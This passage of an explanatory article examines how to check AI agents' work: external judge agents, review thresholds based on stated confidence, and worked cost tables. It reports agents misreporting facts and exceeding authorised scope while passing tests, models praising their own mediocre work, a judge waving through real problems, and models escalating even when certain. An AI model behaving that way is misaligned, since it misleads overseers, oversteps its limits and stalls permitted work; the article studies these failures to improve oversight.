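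Luo and colleagues also tried to teach better checking. They had small models produce solutions, had a stronger model take over to check and repair them, and trained the small models only on the stronger model's part. The share of tasks the small models solved then rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Better repairs could explain some of that gain, so the gain alone doesn't show that the models became better at judging their work.

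### Work without a test

Many tasks have no equivalent of a payment record to check. A program can check whether a button works, but not whether a page is attractive, an essay persuasive or a business plan sensible. Even for code, an agent's work can pass a test while its report is false. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a test in which all 122 labels that coding agents delivered were correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 exceeded their authorised scope.

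This objection limits the case for external checks but does not defeat it. People can often split a vague task into parts and test some of them, and a separate judge can assess the rest. An engineer at Anthropic built a system with a separate judge after finding that Claude confidently praised its own mediocre designs. One agent built web pages, and another opened them in a browser and graded them on coherence, originality, craft and usability. Both agents worked from the same written criteria, which replaced the question "is this beautiful?" with narrower ones.

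The separate judge was also too generous at first. It would identify a real problem, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. The engineer searched its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds to get reasonable grades. He found it far easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

In one comparison, a single agent built a video-game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system, which added a planning agent and a judge, built one that worked but cost more than 20 times as much. A newer model could do more without help, so he concluded that a judge is worth paying for only on tasks the builder can't yet do reliably alone.

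But making a judge more sceptical can simply change its threshold. The engineer describes bugs the judge caught and missed, but not how often it rejected good work. He could have measured that by mixing in some pages that people had already approved.

### Sending doubtful work to a reviewer

If no automatic check exists, a company can pay people to review some of the work and use the agent's confidence to choose which. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the rule for a decision of this kind:

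review if the chance of success is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose agents finish 1,000 tasks and 800 succeed. A review costs $5 and always catches a failure, and an uncaught failure costs $25. The threshold is then 1 − 5/25 = 80%. At an 80% chance of success, accepting the work without review costs 0.2 × $25 = $5 on average, the same as reviewing it.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Succeeded |
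|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 600 |
| 75% | 200 | 150 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

The company accepts the 700 tasks with 95% confidence and reviews the other 300. Each task then has one of four outcomes, which *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses to price a similar choice in content moderation. The 600 accepted successes cost nothing, and the 100 accepted failures cost $25 each, or $2,500. The 300 reviews cost $5 each, or $1,500. They save $25 on each of the 100 failures they catch but save nothing on the 200 successes. The total is $4,000, compared with $5,000 for either reviewing everything or reviewing nothing.

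Now suppose the agent changes in one of three ways, and the company keeps its 80% threshold.

| Change in the agent | Failures accepted | Successes reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | $4,000 |
| States 20 points less confidence on everything | 0 | 800 | $5,000 |
| States 10 points more on everything, up to 100% | 150 | 50 | $4,250 |
| Discriminates better, so that 670 of the 700 tasks it is surest about succeeded | 30 | 130 | $2,250 |

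The more modest agent lets no failures through, but it sends everything to review, which eliminates the savings. The bolder agent requires fewer reviews but lets more failures through. Only better discrimination, meaning a better ability to tell successes from failures, reduces both reviews and undetected failures, and it saves far more money than either change in overall confidence loses.

Reviewers also miss some failures. If they caught only 60% of them, a review would save less, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 5/(0.6 × 25) = 67%. The tasks with 75% confidence would no longer be worth reviewing.

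The company should set the threshold for when an agent acts without asking a person, rather than leave it to the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with a hint and the hint's stated accuracy. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model was as likely to act as to ask a person. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 90% for four others. For two of those four it was over 100%, so by this estimate they would usually ask even if the hint was certain to be right. A model's estimate of its own accuracy didn't predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident but very cautious.

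The threshold for acting rather than asking is fairly easy to change. Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision was four times as bad as asking, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices between acting and asking from 65% to 87%. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of such trade-offs made its choices almost perfect. But the prompt still contained an accuracy figure. Without it, the trained model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply a threshold, but not to work out how likely it was to be right.

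So the company still needs a score that separates good work from bad, though it doesn't have to come from what the agent says. Candidates include Advani's text classifiers and, for companies with access to models' internal activity, the probes that Mammen and colleagues trained on it. A poor score can be worse than none. In a simulation of web tasks in *Critic Experience Bank* (2026), reviewers guided by two common measures of model uncertainty would have checked many correct steps while leaving errors unreviewed.

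The cost of an agent's doubt also depends on what happens next. In the example, doubting good work costs $5 because a person checks it before anything changes. If the airline instead let its agent redo any task it doubted, the same doubt could lead to a second refund of $686.
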